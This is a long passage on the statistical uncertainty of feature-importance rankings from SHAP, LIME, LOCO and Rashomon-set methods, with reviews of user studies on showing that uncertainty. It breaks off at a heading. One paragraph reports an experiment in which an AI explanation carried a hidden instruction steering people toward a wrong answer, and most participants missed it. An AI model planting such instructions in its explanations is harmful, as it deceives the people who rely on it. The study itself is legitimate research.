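Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on neural networks trained on five datasets, including census, bank marketing and credit data. For each dataset, they ran SHAP 50 times on each of 30 predictions and checked how often a verified ranking or set was wrong. The highest error rates for any prediction were 4%, 8% and 12%, below the allowed limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. KernelSHAP's error rates also stayed within the limits, which suggests that mild correlation between its scores did little harm.

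The experiments used the most common result over the 50 runs as the true one. This is least reliable when features are nearly tied, but the tests rarely verify an order in such cases. The experiments covered only local scores, so they provide little evidence about global scores with strong correlations.

The tests often verified little of the ranking. On German credit data, they typically verified only the first one or two ranks, and for more than a quarter of the applicants they could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. A lender that ran SHAP once for each of these applicants would still get a main reason for every refusal, but the output would not show that the reason was uncertain.

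### Sampling until the ranking is secure

Drawing more samples until the test finds a difference raises the risk of a false result, because each repeated test is another chance for error. If two features are tied and an analyst applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points during sampling, the chance that at least one test finds a difference is about 19%.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways to continue sampling. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that allows for repeated checks. After each batch of samples, it compares how likely the scores would be if the leader were really ahead by the observed amount with how likely they would be if the features were tied. It accepts the order when this ratio reaches

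(1 − β) / α

where α is the allowed chance of a false result and β is the allowed chance of missing a real difference. With α at 10% and β at 20%, the ratio has to reach 8.

StableSHAP uses the more powerful ordinary test. If the test can't separate two features, the program discards their samples and draws a new, larger set. It estimates how many samples each feature needs from

n = (1.96 / difference)² × (s₁² + s₂²)

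for a 5% error rate, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of individual samples. If the standard errors of 0.03 for A and B came from 100 samples each, the standard deviations are 0.3 and the formula gives 277 samples per feature. A difference of 0.01, like the one between the lender's fourth and fifth reasons, would need 25 times as many, or about 6,900. The cost rises very quickly as the scores get closer, and no number of samples can settle a true tie.

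Using new samples makes each test independent of the last, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false difference. If two features are tied, three such tests at the 10% level have a 27% chance of separating them at least once. StableSHAP's limit of 10,000 samples per feature restricts the number of tests, but Goldwasser and Hooker make no further correction for repeated testing.

StableSHAP's error rates stayed within the allowed limits in tests, though some reached exactly 10% or 20%. The tests included only predictions for which the program succeeded in at least 90% of runs. This probably excluded many near-ties, where repeated attempts would be most likely to cause errors, so the results are weaker evidence for the hardest cases.

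SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but often failed to finish. Even with up to 50,000 samples, in nine of ten settings it verified the order of the top five features too rarely for its error rate to be measured. It did much better when it only had to verify which features were in the top five.

### The same problem in LIME

According to *Green LIME* (2025), the most frequent criticism of LIME is that repeated runs disagree. Goldwasser and Hooker adapted their approach to a version of LIME that selects features one at a time and draws new data at each step. Because each selection is a separate test, they divided the allowed error rate by the number of features to select. The highest error rate was 8%, in a setting that allowed 20%. On two of the five datasets, the method could not establish the order of the top five features, even with up to 100,000 samples.

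In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on each of 50 predictions from four datasets and counted how many top-ranked features had scores that barely overlapped with one another across runs. For random forests, SHAP had at least as many clearly separated top features as LIME in 74% to 100% of predictions, depending on the dataset.

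Their measure describes how much single runs vary, while a standard error describes the uncertainty of an average. Averaging 50 runs can reveal a reliable order even when the scores from single runs overlap a lot. But the variation between single runs matters more for a lender that runs the software only once per applicant.

### What the extra security costs

Once an analyst has the case-level scores, computing rank intervals takes little time. Neuhof and Benjamini report that Holm's procedure ran ten times faster than TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for decision trees that produced the scores. Min-P took longer because it repeats the tests on many resampled datasets.

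Reducing the sampling error takes more computation. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025), four methods needed about 31,000 to 138,000 samples to find the top features among 14 in census data, but only about 16,000 to 57,000 among 20 in German credit data. Having more features therefore doesn't necessarily make the top ones harder to find.

Hwang and colleagues report that one run of SHAP on 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per borrower. Five runs would be practical for one refusal letter, but would take about five days for all 9,000 borrowers.

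### Which approach has more power

Goldwasser and Hooker compared the power of their test (its chance of detecting a real difference) with that of Neuhof and Benjamini's method on the German credit data. Goldwasser and Hooker's test tended to verify more of the top ranks at every error rate they tried.

Much of this advantage comes from making fewer claims. With 20 features, Neuhof and Benjamini's method runs 380 tests. At the 5% level, Holm's procedure requires the clearest difference to have a z value of at least 3.65, compared with 1.96 for the test of the leader against the runner-up. Separating A from B at the stricter threshold would take about 3.5 times as many samples. The threshold falls as other pairs pass, so the actual increase in samples is often smaller.

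In return, Neuhof and Benjamini's method gives an interval for every feature, which is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a low-ranked feature might belong near the top. Its paired tests also gain power when two features' scores rise and fall together across cases, whereas Goldwasser and Hooker's test assumes independence. The comparison on the German credit data used local scores, so it doesn't show which method would have more power on global scores computed from the same cases. For a top K set of correlated global scores, Sood's test needs neither the correction for all pairs nor the assumption of independence.

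### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals describe one model, so they don't account for how the ranking might change with another training sample or another equally accurate model. This can be the larger source of uncertainty. When Thackshanaramana reran KernelSHAP on the same model and input, the variance was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. TreeSHAP gave identical results in all ten runs, so an interval for its sampling error would have no width, however much its results varied between models.

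The interval also can't correct a badly chosen importance measure. In the earlier example, changing the baseline reversed the order of two features. The calculation involved no sampling, so the rank intervals would have zero width under either baseline.

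## Uncertainty across models and about the world

A geneticist who ranks genes to learn about a disease needs an interval that also allows for changes in the model. In their paper on the software package *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an importance score can describe: one finished model, the learning method that produced it, or the process that generated the data. An analyst has to retrain the model to describe the learning method, and also needs a model close to the best possible predictor to describe the process.

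### Correcting for shared data

To see how much a score depends on the training sample, an analyst can split the data at random many times, each time training a model on one part and computing the score on the other. Suppose 15 splits give an average score of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.06 / √15, or about 0.015, and a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.43.

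This interval is too narrow because the formula treats the 15 scores as independent. If each training set contains two-thirds of the cases, one unusual patient will influence about ten of the 15 models. The formula also implies that 1,500 splits would shrink the standard error to 0.0015, even though the extra splits would add no new patients.

In 2003 Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction. With m splits, it replaces the factor 1/m in the formula for the squared standard error with a larger one:

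squared standard error = (1/m + n_test / n_train) × variance of the m scores

With 15 splits and a test set half the size of the training set, the factor rises from 0.067 to 0.567. The interval becomes about 2.9 (√8.5) times as wide and runs from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding more splits hardly narrows it, because n_test / n_train stays the same.

*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) calls the factor heuristic, but reports that Nadeau and Bengio found the corrected method clearly better than the uncorrected one. If the corrected interval in the example had exactly 95% coverage, the uncorrected one would contain the true value about 53% of the time. Burk and colleagues call the corrected coverage "improved (though still imperfect)". The method assumes normally distributed scores, and researchers have tested it mainly on permutation importance, so its coverage for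 LOCO is less certain.

A feature's importance interval can lie above zero even when the feature has no effect on the outcome. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases in which the outcome was 2·x1 + x3 plus noise. Another feature, x2, was correlated with x1 but had no effect of its own. The corrected interval for x2's permutation importance still ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The models probably did use x2 a little, so the interval is reasonable as a description of the learning method. But x2's score was less than a thousandth of x1's, and a researcher who looked only at statistical significance would have counted both as discoveries.

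More strangely, LOCO's intervals in the same example excluded zero for both x2 and x4 when it used one split of the data and a random forest. The software's default settings may be the cause. With four features, the program considers two randomly chosen ones at each split of a tree, but with three it considers only one. The forest without x4 could therefore predict worse for a reason unrelated to x4. A different test, which replaced each feature with an artificial copy that kept its correlations with the others, found no significant importance for x2 or x4.

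### Importance in the population

Population importance describes the data-generating process directly. It is the lowest error any predictor could achieve without the feature, minus the lowest error any could achieve with it. If the best possible predictor of a disease has an average squared error of 12 without a biomarker and 10 with it, the biomarker's population importance is 2.

Nobody has the best possible predictor, so the analyst trains one model with the biomarker and one without. Williamson and colleagues' *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) gives conditions under which the difference between the two models' errors yields a valid interval for population importance. The analyst can use any learning method that meets these conditions, and the interval then only has to account for uncertainty from the limited number of cases.

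The crucial condition is that the model's excess error, the gap between its error and the best possible error, must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. For squared error, this means that the typical distance between the model's predictions and the best possible ones must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so 16 times as much data must more than halve that distance.

Flexible models probably don't learn this quickly. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, cite theory that large neural networks with d features typically learn more slowly than n^(−1/(d + 2)). Even at that rate, halving the distance with 20 features would take 2^22, or about four million, times as much data. Learning can be faster if the outcome depends on a simpler underlying structure, but Paillard and colleagues think these models are still unlikely to meet the condition.

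If the condition fails, collecting more data can make the interval less reliable. Suppose the model's excess error biases the score by half a standard error, and this bias shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4). A 95% interval then contains the true importance 92% of the time. With 16 times as much data, the standard error falls to a quarter but the bias only halves, so coverage drops to 83%. With 256 times as much data, coverage is 48%.

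### Where the model's error comes from

Paillard and colleagues build their argument on a decomposition that they take from Williamson and colleagues:

measured error − best possible error = test-set sampling error + model's excess error + small remainder

They then divide the excess error into three parts:

- Approximation error arises when no model of the chosen type can represent the true relationship.
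- Estimation error arises because the training data are limited.
- Optimisation error arises from arbitrary choices in training, such as a neural network's random starting weights.

LOCO subtracts one model's error from another's, so the error in a LOCO score is

excess error without the feature − excess error with it + sampling error

Suppose the two trained models for the biomarker have errors of 16 and 13 instead of the ideal 12 and 10. The excess errors are 4 and 3, and the LOCO score is 3 instead of 2. If the analyst trains ten such pairs and averages their scores, the result varies less from one analysis to the next, but it is still about 3 because averaging doesn't remove the bias.

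The alternative is to average the models' predictions first and explain the combined model. If the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average prediction has no error at all. For LOCO with squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive this formula, ignoring sampling error:

error of the combined model's score = error of the averaged scores × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

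where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55, so the biomarker's score would fall from 3 to 2.55.

Combining models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. The formula is less general than it looks because its proof cancels the shared errors of the models with and without the feature, which is justified only if those errors are equal. Improving both models can make the score less accurate. If one model's excess error fell from 4 to 3 and the other's from 3 to 1, the error in the biomarker's score would rise from 1 to 2. The case for combined models therefore depends heavily on the experiments.

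### Tests of combined models

Paillard and colleagues tested LOCO on three artificial formulas with 20 features, many of them irrelevant or nearly so. They ran each test on 512 cases with 100 random seeds. Explaining a combined neural network consistently gave more accurate scores than averaging the explanations of its member networks, and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The advantage held in another simulation with 100 features, and rankings from different parts of the data also agreed more closely.

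These benchmarks suit the method because both neural networks and random forests could learn all three formulas almost perfectly from enough noise-free data. That leaves almost no approximation error, the kind of error that combining similar models can't fix. The gain could be smaller on real data that the chosen type of model fits badly.

The researchers also used gene measurements from 572 breast cancer patients. They kept ten genes that earlier work had linked to the cancer's subtypes and shuffled the values of 40 others among patients so that they carried no information. Combined models ranked more of the ten genes near the top. But shuffling also removed the correlations between the 40 genes and the ten, so the task was easier than a real search, where an irrelevant gene can correlate strongly with a relevant one.

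Their largest test used blood samples from 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a health research database. They predicted body mass index from the 50 of 2,922 proteins that had the strongest individual associations with it. Ten models combined explained 62% of the variation, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models.

Both approaches gave high importance to known markers of obesity, such as leptin, a hormone made by fat cells. The combined model also gave clear importance to two proteins related to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. When the researchers averaged the individual models' scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. Earlier research links both proteins to fat mass, which makes the combined model's result plausible, but there is no known true ranking to confirm it. The individual models' settings varied widely, so some of the models may have been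 poor, which would make averaging their explanations look worse than it usually is.

The choice matters much less for some other methods. Permutation importance compares the same model's performance on intact and shuffled data, which cancels much of the model's error, and Paillard and colleagues found barely visible gains from combining models. For marginal SHAP scores of a single prediction, the two approaches give the same result, because the averaged model's scores equal the average of the individual models' scores. This holds only if the analyst keeps the signs when averaging. If a feature scores +1 in one model and −1 in another, its average absolute score is 1, but its score in the combined model is 0.

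A better score also does not guarantee a valid interval. The UK Biobank error bars show one standard deviation across five overlapping training sets, and the combined model does not show how much its member models differ.

### Intervals for narrower claims

Two other methods from 2026 provide intervals by addressing an easier question or making a stronger assumption. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) estimates how much a trained collection of models relies on a feature. The original LOCO method does this by setting aside test cases, which leaves fewer cases for training. LOCO-AdaMP instead builds on LOCO-MP, an earlier method that trains many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features.

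To score a feature for one patient, LOCO-MP averages the predictions of the small models trained without that patient, then averages the predictions of only those also trained without the feature. The patient's LOCO score is the difference between the errors of these two averages. The scores from all patients give an interval for the feature's importance without retraining or separate test data.

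LOCO-MP predicts badly when few features matter. If five out of 500 features are relevant and each small model uses 20, about 81% of the models will contain no relevant feature. Cheng and Zheng therefore draw features with high scores more often in later rounds. They prove that the intervals remain valid in large samples under mild conditions, even though the same data are used to choose the features. In simulations, their method predicted substantially better than LOCO-MP and detected important features more often. Its intervals measure a feature's importance to the trained collection of models rather than in the population, so the collection doesn't need to be close to the best possible predictor.

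Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, study models that add up a separate curve for each feature. One curve might show how predicted weight changes with age. Analysts usually measure the uncertainty of these curves by retraining the model on many resampled datasets. Fang and colleagues change the training to average decision trees instead of adding them up, which lets them calculate an interval around each curve from a single training run.

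Their theory assumes that the true relationship is also a sum of separate effects. In the earlier example of two genes that determine a disease only in combination, each gene's curve would be flat in a large sample, with a narrow interval around it.

### Importance across all good models

Retraining shows only the models that one procedure tends to produce, whereas the Rashomon set includes all the good ones. The simplest summary gives a feature's lowest and highest importance across the set. If even the lowest value is high, every good model relies heavily on the feature.

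The whole distribution of a feature's importance across models can be more informative than the range. In *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022) examined 350 logistic regression models that predicted death among 20,000 intensive care patients from 21 measurements. Each model's loss was at most 5% above the lowest. Creatinine, a sign of kidney function, ranked 14th in importance in the best model and 13th on average, but was in the top seven in 19 of the 350 models. A hospital that wanted to avoid an expensive test could look for a model that relies on creatinine instead.

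Ning and colleagues also studied records of 7,214 people to see which of six features predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. Race ranked second in the best model by average absolute SHAP score. Across the 350 models, its average importance was slightly negative, with a 95% interval that included zero. Ning and colleagues conclude that race's importance in the best model was probably random noise.

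That conclusion goes too far, because they changed the importance measure as well as the models. The first measure was race's effect on the predictions, and the second was its contribution to accuracy, which is negative if a feature makes predictions worse. The best model could therefore have used race heavily without gaining any accuracy from it, which would still matter to someone investigating discrimination.

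The distribution also depends on how the researchers choose the models, because a Rashomon set has no natural probabilities. Although 19 of 350 models relied on creatinine, this doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that creatinine is important, since drawing the models differently could have changed that number.

### Intervals for the unknown true model

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct intervals that should contain the score from the true model 95% of the time. They propose three methods:

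- The frequentist method collects every model accurate enough that it could be the true one, and reports the lowest and highest scores among them.
- The Bayesian method starts with assumptions about which models are likely, updates them with the data, draws models from the result and reports the middle 95% of their scores.
- The conformal method draws models from the same kind of starting assumptions and uses each one to generate artificial outcomes. It trains a new model on those outcomes and records how far the new model's score is from the known true score. The typical size of these misses determines the width of the interval.

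They compared these methods with refitting a linear model 100 times. Each simulated dataset had 100 cases and three features, two of which had a 0.99 correlation.

| Method | Intervals containing the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

Refitting produced narrow intervals that missed the true importance about half the time. In one example, only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome. The refitted models consistently underestimated its importance, and because their estimates were similar, the wrong score looked precise.

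The Bayesian and conformal intervals are much narrower than the frequentist ones, but they depend on the starting assumptions. In one simple setting, Marx and colleagues gave the true coefficients a different average from the one the methods assumed. The share of Bayesian intervals that contained the truth fell to 75%, while the share for conformal intervals was still 99%. All three guarantees also assume that the analyst's class of models includes the true one, which nobody can check directly in a real medical dataset.

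On real data, the conformal intervals were sometimes narrow enough to be useful. They showed that engine size, horsepower and weight clearly mattered for cars' fuel economy. On a protein dataset, they supported hardly any conclusions about which features mattered more.

### Leaving two features unranked

An interval for each feature still doesn't show whether good models agree on the order of two features. In this invented example, three equally good models score four features:

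| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.03 |

A chart of the averages would rank the features A, B, C, D. Error bars showing the range across models would run from 4 to 10 for A and from 3 to 9 for B. This overlap would probably make a reader doubt the order, but A is ahead of B in every model. The bars for C and D would be very short, which would make their scores look precise, but C ranks higher in some models and D in others.

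A partial order records only the comparisons on which all the models agree. Here it places A above B and B above both C and D, but does not rank C against D. The order is therefore incomplete. Completeness is one of three properties, and no ranking can have all three when good models disagree. Rank intervals for a fixed model also compare features in pairs, but they test for differences across cases instead of requiring agreement across models.

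Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show the benefit with five neural networks in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They generated the data from a formula in which x1 and x2 had interchangeable roles, x3 had a smaller effect and x4 had none. In the case they explained, x1 and x2 also had the same value, so neither should have ranked higher. The average SHAP scores were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1. Four of the five networks ranked x2 first, but the exception was the second most accurate.

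The partial order placed x1 and x2 above x3 but did not rank them against each other. It omitted x4 because x4 raised the prediction in some networks and lowered it in others. The scores of x1 and x2 varied the most between networks, so error bars would have made them look the least reliable, even though both ranked above x3 in every network.

For some kinds of model, such as those that add up a separate curve for each feature, Laberge and colleagues can check every model in the Rashomon set instead of a sample. They did this for models of house prices. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage was a clear reason for the low price in the best model, but its effect had the opposite direction in some other good models, so the partial order left it out. For one of the most expensive houses, the overall quality of the building ranked first in every good model, and the next three features stayed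 unranked.

Laberge and colleagues also modelled the scores from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no previous offences, who had a score of 6, with a 54-year-old white man with three previous offences, who had a score of 3. In the best model, race was one reason for the gap. In other models whose loss was at most 2% higher, race narrowed the gap. Age was the most important reason in every model. Laberge and colleagues had no access to COMPAS itself, and their models used seven features while COMPAS uses 137, so these results don't show that COMPAS ignores race.

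The analyst has to decide how much worse than the best a model can be and still count as good. If the limit is too strict, the partial order may miss real disagreement. If it is too loose, one poor model can eliminate a comparison that all the better ones support, and as the limit loosens further, eventually no comparisons remain. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the number of surviving comparisons against the limit and choosing a limit where loosening it slightly would remove few of them. This is sensible, but it doesn't give the partial order a known error rate such as 5%. The frequentist method of Marx and colleagues sets the limit from a chosen error rate, but its intervals were about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones.

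### A precise answer to the wrong question

Even a valid interval for population importance may not answer the reader's question. If a hospital records the same blood test twice, each copy has a population importance of exactly zero, like the lender's duplicate income columns under LOCO. With enough data, both intervals would be very narrow, and a doctor could confidently conclude that the blood test is useless when it might be the best predictor available.

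The mistake is harder to notice when an association looks like a cause. Marx and colleagues warn that even an explanation of the true data-generating distribution does not in general have causal implications. In the UK Biobank study, leptin helped to predict body mass index. Fat cells make leptin, so a high level may be largely a result of obesity. A company that took leptin's importance as evidence that it causes obesity might develop a drug to lower it. Because leptin suppresses appetite, the drug could make patients gain weight. Measuring more people would narrow the interval around leptin's importance but would not show whether leptin affects weight or the reverse.

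## Tests with readers: does showing the uncertainty help?

An interval around a score or a rank can improve a decision only if the reader understands it. In the earlier example, the data could not show whether feature A or B ranked higher, but both clearly ranked above C. Readers who trust the order of the bars will wrongly treat A's lead over B as established, while readers who distrust the whole chart will ignore the clear evidence that A and B both rank above C. A good display would lead readers to leave A and B unranked relative to each other but still place both above C.

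Showing the uncertainty should also lead to better decisions, which is harder to achieve. If genes A and B cost the same to test, a geneticist who can test only one should still choose A, because A is more likely to be the more important gene. Knowing that A's lead is uncertain doesn't change that choice. But if B costs a tenth as much to test, the geneticist has a good reason to choose B instead.

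Experiments therefore need to measure understanding and decisions separately. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), a study of uncertainty charts in general, did this by asking users on every trial for both a probability estimate and a decision about an intervention. According to *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), the results of many such experiments conflict, probably because researchers often use measures that don't match their stated goals.

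### Showing uncertainty or shifting importance

In *Show or Suppress?*, the most direct test of uncertainty in importance scores, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) asked online workers to decide whether a winery should accept or reject wines. A model predicted each wine's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, using five chemical properties, and participants had to accept wines they thought scored above 50. The measurements of alcohol and vinegar taint contained errors, which made the importance scores uncertain too.

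The researchers compared five displays:

- the prediction without any importance scores
- a bar chart of LIME scores
- the same chart with a ± number beside each score, giving a 90% interval
- a chart of adjusted scores that depended less on the uncertain measurements
- the adjusted chart with its remaining uncertainty

To adjust the scores, they added a penalty to LIME that shrinks the scores of uncertain features and shifts importance to the others. These are the scores for one wine:

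| | Alcohol | Vinegar taint | Sulphur dioxide | Sulphates | pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2.5 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Adjusted | +1.3 | −0.5 | +1.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Alcohol had the largest original score, but sulphur dioxide had the largest adjusted score, even though the model was the same. Participants could switch to the original scores for comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted chart might still lead some people to think the uncertain features barely affect the model.

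Of the 270 people who attempted the study, 147 passed a screening quiz and finished, and the analysis included 131. Each participant used two of the displays, with 15 wines per display, so about 52 people used each display. Participants rated their trust from −3 to 3.

| Display | Correct decisions out of 15 | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| Original scores with uncertainty | 12.0 | No significant change |
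| Adjusted scores | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Adjusted scores with uncertainty | 13.6 | 1.87 |

Adding uncertainty to the original scores made no significant difference to accuracy, trust, confidence or how helpful people found the system. It did increase the time they spent on each wine, from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. The researchers made many comparisons and counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, so they could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

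The adjusted scores without uncertainty significantly improved accuracy, trust and confidence compared with the original scores. However, the model's prediction was on the correct side of 50 for every wine, so anyone who always followed it would have made 15 correct decisions. A display could therefore improve accuracy just by making people more willing to follow the model. Wang and colleagues expect adjusted scores to increase trust in wrong predictions too.

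Showing uncertainty may affect people differently, even if the average result doesn't show it. In an exploratory analysis of people shown the original scores with uncertainty, those who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave estimates that were about 2.1 points away from the model's, compared with 3.6 points for the others.

The paper also concludes that showing uncertainty helps people understand the system. That conclusion rests on interviews with 12 people from a university, because the larger study didn't measure understanding. Some interviewees could see how an error in the alcohol reading affected its score. Others thought the prediction had become less certain, although the new numbers only broke down the uncertainty they had already seen.

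The study didn't measure whether people stopped ranking features that the data could not separate, so it leaves the main question about rankings open. The uncertainty also came from faulty measurements of a particular wine, rather than from the choice of test cases or the training of the model.

### Showing several rankings of one model

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, tried a different way of making readers more careful. They had interviewed ten machine-learning developers and found that all of them used the standard global SHAP ranking, by average absolute score. In 2020 they showed seven of these developers the standard ranking of a model, followed by three more rankings of the same model:

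- the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores
- the same difference without the most extreme 5% at each end
- the share of cases in which the feature was among the top three

The order of the features could change considerably depending on how their importance was summarized. In a model that predicted income, capital loss ranked eighth by average score but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain had a higher average score than working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

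The developers became less sure that they understood the model. One said, "I'm not sure which one to trust." Five of the seven discussed investigating features whose position changed between rankings, and three looked for features that ranked highly in every ranking. Another developer found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is almost certainly a data error. These are signs of useful caution, because the developers kept using features that ranked consistently and checked the others.

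But the study had no scored questions, so it can't show whether the developers' understanding improved or only their confidence fell. Everyone saw the standard ranking first, so extra time with the model could also have changed their answers. The four rankings measured different things, so developers who doubted which to trust may have misunderstood them.

The developers worried most about time. One said that people under pressure at work might not look at the extra rankings. Okeson and colleagues point out that the developers were seeing these rankings for the first time and might become faster with practice. They also note that other charts in the first set already showed how the scores varied between cases, but not prominently enough to prevent overconfidence.

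People can notice that explanations disagree when they see them side by side. In Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), practitioners compared two methods' explanations of the same prediction and said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. But they were answering a direct question about disagreement, and a reader who sees only one chart can't make that comparison.

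### Indirect evidence from 2025 and 2026

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how readers use intervals on a feature ranking. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, for example, examines which features stay important under uncertainty and whether the intervals match the variation from retraining, but its experiments don't involve readers. Two recent studies with people provide indirect evidence, because they showed uncertainty about a model's answers rather than about a ranking.

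*Why not both?* (2025) combined prediction uncertainty with feature importance. The abstract reports 120 participants, but the methods section reports 112. Participants guessed whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, saw a model's prediction, and then made a final decision. One group saw only the prediction, another also saw the model's confidence, and a third also saw how often the model correctly identified people in each income group. A fourth group saw all of this plus local and global SHAP charts.

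The charts improved people's understanding of the model, including their ability to identify its most important features. But the charts didn't clearly improve decisions more than the confidence figures did. Accuracy rose mainly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, people who saw the charts became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's advice, which may mean they relied on it too much.

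More information could also stop people from adjusting their reliance to the uncertainty. People who saw only the prediction and its confidence reported relying on the model 19% more when it was confident, while the groups with additional information reported almost no difference. The comparison with the chart group isn't entirely fair, because its members had to pass a test on reading the charts to take part.

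*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) varied how much detail readers saw about a language model's uncertainty. The study gave 192 people the model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of its reasoning, or coloured highlights on uncertain words.

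Highlighting words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Figures for each step made people less likely to open links or search the web, and less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest with no uncertainty shown.

Detail may not have caused all these effects, because the groups also differed in the type of graphic they saw and in how the uncertainty was calculated. The figures also often understated the uncertainty, so following them more closely would not necessarily have helped. Still, the results suggest that a display should not be judged by agreement or confidence alone.

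### Options for displaying an uncertain ranking

The table applies several displays to features A, B and C:

| Display | What the reader sees | Tests with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A 0.40 ± 0.06, B 0.35 ± 0.06, C 0.10 ± 0.04 | Wang and colleagues, for measurement errors |
| Error bars or curves | The same intervals drawn on the chart | Pilot studies of curves only |
| Rank intervals | A 1–2, B 1–2, C 3 | None known |
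| Tied groups | A and B, followed by C | None known |
| A sentence | "A and B might swap places with different patients. We did not retrain the model." | None known |

Error bars are easy to add to existing charts, and methods such as *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) already calculate an interval for each feature's weight. But readers still have to work out whether two features differ, and they can't reliably tell from whether the bars overlap. Wang and colleagues first tried drawing the uncertainty as curves, but many lay people struggled to learn to read them, so their main study used ± numbers.

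Rank intervals show more directly how certain the order is. A reader could still take "1–2" as evidence that A and B are equally important, when it only means that the data don't establish which ranks higher. Readers could make the same mistake with tied groups, but these need the least interpretation because the display no longer puts A above B.

Grouping tied features doesn't always work. In the bicycle model, temperature scored significantly higher than month, but working day did not differ significantly from either. Putting all three in one group would hide the difference between temperature and month, while separating those two would force working day into one group or the other. A diagram of the significant differences would avoid this problem but would be harder to read than a list.

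Readers can also misunderstand what "uncertainty" refers to. In *FINCH* (2025), a study of charts showing how features interact, the uncertainty display confused experienced machine-learning users at first, though they eventually understood it. One thought it showed uncertainty about the model's prediction. A sentence naming what the analyst varied could prevent this mistake. It could also warn that an interval for one model doesn't show how much the results would change if the model were retrained.

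Software can also use the uncertainty without showing it to readers. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), researchers hid the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation marked as important, then asked 31 people to identify the digits. People made mistakes 30.7% of the time when the software had chosen explanations with low uncertainty, compared with 25.7% for ordinary LIME. More mistakes suggest that the hidden parts were more important. This supports using uncertainty to select explanations, but doesn't show whether readers can use it themselves.

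### Readers may ignore it

A hurried reader may look only at the order of the bars. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict, with an AI's help, which university students would drop out. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

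The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. People spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. If readers treat rankings the same way, they may be least likely to notice a warning when the ranking confirms what they already believe.

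Experts can also accept wrong answers when a system displays its uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts accepted wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses. This doesn't prove that they ignored the uncertainty scores, because half of those responses concerned wrong classifications with low uncertainty. Paying close attention to a low score would have made an expert more likely to accept the mistake.

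Some evidence suggests that showing people uncertainty can make them think more carefully. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 lay people used a system to help them make decisions. Interviews with the participants suggested that seeing the uncertainty of the system's predictions led them to reason more analytically and rely less on the system when they shouldn't.

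Another response is to show less at first. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that extra information burdens people, especially those without technical expertise, and suggests letting them ask for more in a dialogue. But a reader who doesn't know that a ranking is uncertain has little reason to ask. Tied groups seem a better default, because even someone who only glances at the list will see that A and B share a place.

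### Readers may misread it

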